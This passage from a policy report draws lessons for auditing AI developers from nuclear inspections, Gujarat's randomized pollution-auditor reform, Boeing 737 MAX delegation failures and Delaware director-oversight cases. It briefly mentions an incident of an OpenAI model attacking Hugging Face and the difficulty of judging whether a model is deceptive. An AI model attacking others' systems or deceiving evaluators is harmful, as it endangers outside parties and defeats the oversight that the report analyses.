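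Both layers of checking failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that the reactor's lid had corroded until only three-eighths of an inch of metal held in the coolant, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The NRC had let the owner put off an inspection that could have found the damage sooner. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC did this largely to spare the company the cost of a shutdown.

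### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

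The findings about surveillance and threats can both be true. Regular inspections of every company support the people inside who already want to comply, and reassure them that competitors can't cheat. But a company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has less reason to keep that promise once the threat has passed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

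Short and Toffel's result about poor records is a problem for anyone who hopes a voluntary programme will reform the worst companies. Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, the kind they would expect to break their promises. For AI, this suggests that governments should begin regular inspections of all frontier developers while relations are good. A promise that officials extract from one company after a scandal is probably worth less.

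### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside checker isn't much use if the company can choose a lenient one. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator.

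Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state had safeguards on paper. It certified auditors, limited how many factories each team could audit, made factories change auditors after three years and could strike off auditors who cheated. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

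Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
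- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

The researchers also had engineers secretly recheck some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings at these factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only about 56% were. For soot and dust, auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

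Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one. A shortage of honest or competent auditors was therefore not the old system's main problem.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

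Honest reports changed the behaviour of factories that had reason to fear them, probably because the regulator threatened severe penalties far more often for the worst pollution. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power and water more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

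Duflo and colleagues couldn't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence of the bonus's effect. They tentatively estimate the net benefit at $6,000 per factory, but warn that over a longer period the engineers doing the rechecks might start colluding with the auditors.

According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers had complained that the regulator never used the audit reports, and in 2010 a court ordered it to act on them. The regulator approved the new approach in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor an official can pick a friendly one (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

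### AI developers that choose their own auditors

Under the White House Accord, AI companies are to hire their own outside auditors, which was how Gujarat's factories did it before the reform. A simple model shows what would keep such an auditor honest. Let $V$ be the future profit an auditor expects from a client, and $d$ the extra chance of losing that client after an unfavourable report. Let $p$ be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and $L$ what the auditor would lose if that happened. Honesty pays if

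$$pL > dV$$

Suppose an AI company is worth $20 million in future profit to its auditor, and a bad report makes the company 50 percentage points more likely to leave. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million in expected profit. If exposure would cost $60 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected penalty for lying is $3 million, so lying is more profitable. If another team repeats a fifth of the tests and would catch the lie in any of them, the expected penalty rises to $12 million and honesty is more profitable. If a public body assigns the auditor and the company can't dismiss it, a bad report no longer puts the auditor's future profit at risk, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to make honesty more profitable.

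These numbers are invented, but AI auditors may well face more temptation than Gujarat's did. The Gujarat trial involved a few dozen audit firms and hundreds of factories, whereas only six companies agreed to the Accord's auditing deadline. An auditor that loses one of the six loses a sixth of those potential clients.

Concern for reputation may instead encourage auditors to be rigorous. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more to gain from being known for good work, though they think American experience shows that this incentive isn't reliable. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that a reviewer that depends on a company for access can still be blunt, but the company can choose not to invite it back.

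In an AI version of the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors at a fixed fee. Assignments should probably last longer than a year, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial audits.

Rechecking audits would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where the second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. Two competent teams can disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive because they gave it different tasks, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that either had lied. Random rechecks would work better on matters of fact, such as whether the monitoring software was on.

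The audit reports would also need to have consequences. Even under Illinois's audit law, an honest report that leads to no penalty may have little effect on a developer's conduct, as was the case for factories slightly over the limit.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aviation has strict written rules, a long record of accidents to learn from, and a regulator that can ground aircraft. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

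In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent wrong data to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the plane handle differently from earlier 737s in some steep manoeuvres.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself. By the time it certified the 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure".

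The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating and reported in September 2020. Some of its main findings concerned information that never reached the right people at the FAA:

- MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.
- During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.
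- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Four employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and didn't report it to the agency.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, the plane would have been less attractive to airlines, and Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a promised discount of $1 million per aircraft. The employees who were supposed to protect the public therefore worked for a company that would lose money if they raised the issue.

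Besides delegation, another failure was the FAA's decision to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The FAA then kept the MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months. It required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how often the system could act, and it required pilots to train in a simulator. It also took back the final inspection of each new MAX, and began returning some of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

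In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf and forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical new design feature, including how pilots will react, before it delegates the approval.

Problems remained after these reforms. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The next month, an expert review ordered by Congress found that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against the FAA's representatives, but that managers could still punish them through pay and the order of layoffs.

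A government agency for AI would probably have to delegate too, since developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Boeing's case suggests that the agency should be selective about what it delegates. A developer's staff could carry out routine tests, while the agency itself examined new abilities and the assumptions behind the safety case. The agency would also need to hear directly from the people who ran the tests, especially when a result weighed against launching the model.

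### When directors must watch for danger

Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. Shareholders rarely win such cases in Delaware, because directors only have to make a good-faith effort. The plaintiffs must show that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored what they learned from it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three people in 2015, and the company stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

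The directors replied that the company had followed food safety regulations and that managers had told them about operations in general. The court found this insufficient. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it. Passing a regulator's inspections didn't show that the directors had done so.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that after the first crash the directors accepted management's assurances that the MAX was safe. The judge let the main claim against the directors continue. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation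 safety experience.

Neither case reached a trial, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty. But the rulings give directors of AI companies good reason to ask for regular safety reports. The risk of a model attacking other companies' computers is at least as central to a frontier developer's business as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker's. If shareholders sued over an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, they would want to know whether the board had set up a way to hear about the warning signs that staff saw in May.

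However, the duty requires directors only to pay attention, so a board that carefully studies a dangerous test result and approves the launch anyway is probably safe from this kind of suit. Courts are more willing to enforce the duty where the law sets safety rules than where a company has merely taken a business risk, so state AI laws could make directors more careful even if the fines are small.

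### How closely AI resembles these industries

| | Who did the checking | Who chose the checkers | What a bad result could lead to | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company | The company | Embarrassment | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Nuclear power | INPO and the NRC | The industry and the government | Higher premiums or a shutdown | Probably safer plants, with serious lapses |
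| Gujarat after the reform | Auditors, with random rechecks | The researchers, by lot | Closure or loss of power and water | Less pollution, mainly at the dirtiest factories |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Boeing | Delay or costly pilot training | Staff withheld important information |

AI most resembles nuclear power in the number of companies and in how one company's accident affects the rest. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer would bring restrictions on all of them, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But AI developers compete fiercely for customers and staff, while nuclear operators mostly did not. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn commercial secrets, so peer inspection would probably need a neutral body with its own staff.

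The other industries all had more usable measures of danger than AI does. Regulators can weigh toxic emissions and count crashes or emergency reactor shutdowns. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness only because the law made factories report their emissions, and they doubted that a similar study was possible in many other industries. Nobody could yet repeat their study for AI developers, because there is no agreed quantity to use in place of emissions. Consistent public reports of incidents would be a start, although they would reveal little about dangers that had not yet caused an incident.

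AI models are also released faster than aircraft are certified. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012 and received approval five years later. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra. An annual audit can establish whether a developer follows its own procedures, but it would come too late for most decisions about particular models.

The NRC partly addresses this problem by stationing its own inspectors full time at every nuclear power plant, so they don't have to wait for a scheduled visit. OpenAI's "embedded assessors" have a similar position inside the company. But the NRC's inspectors work for an agency that can shut down the plant, and the operator can't send them away.
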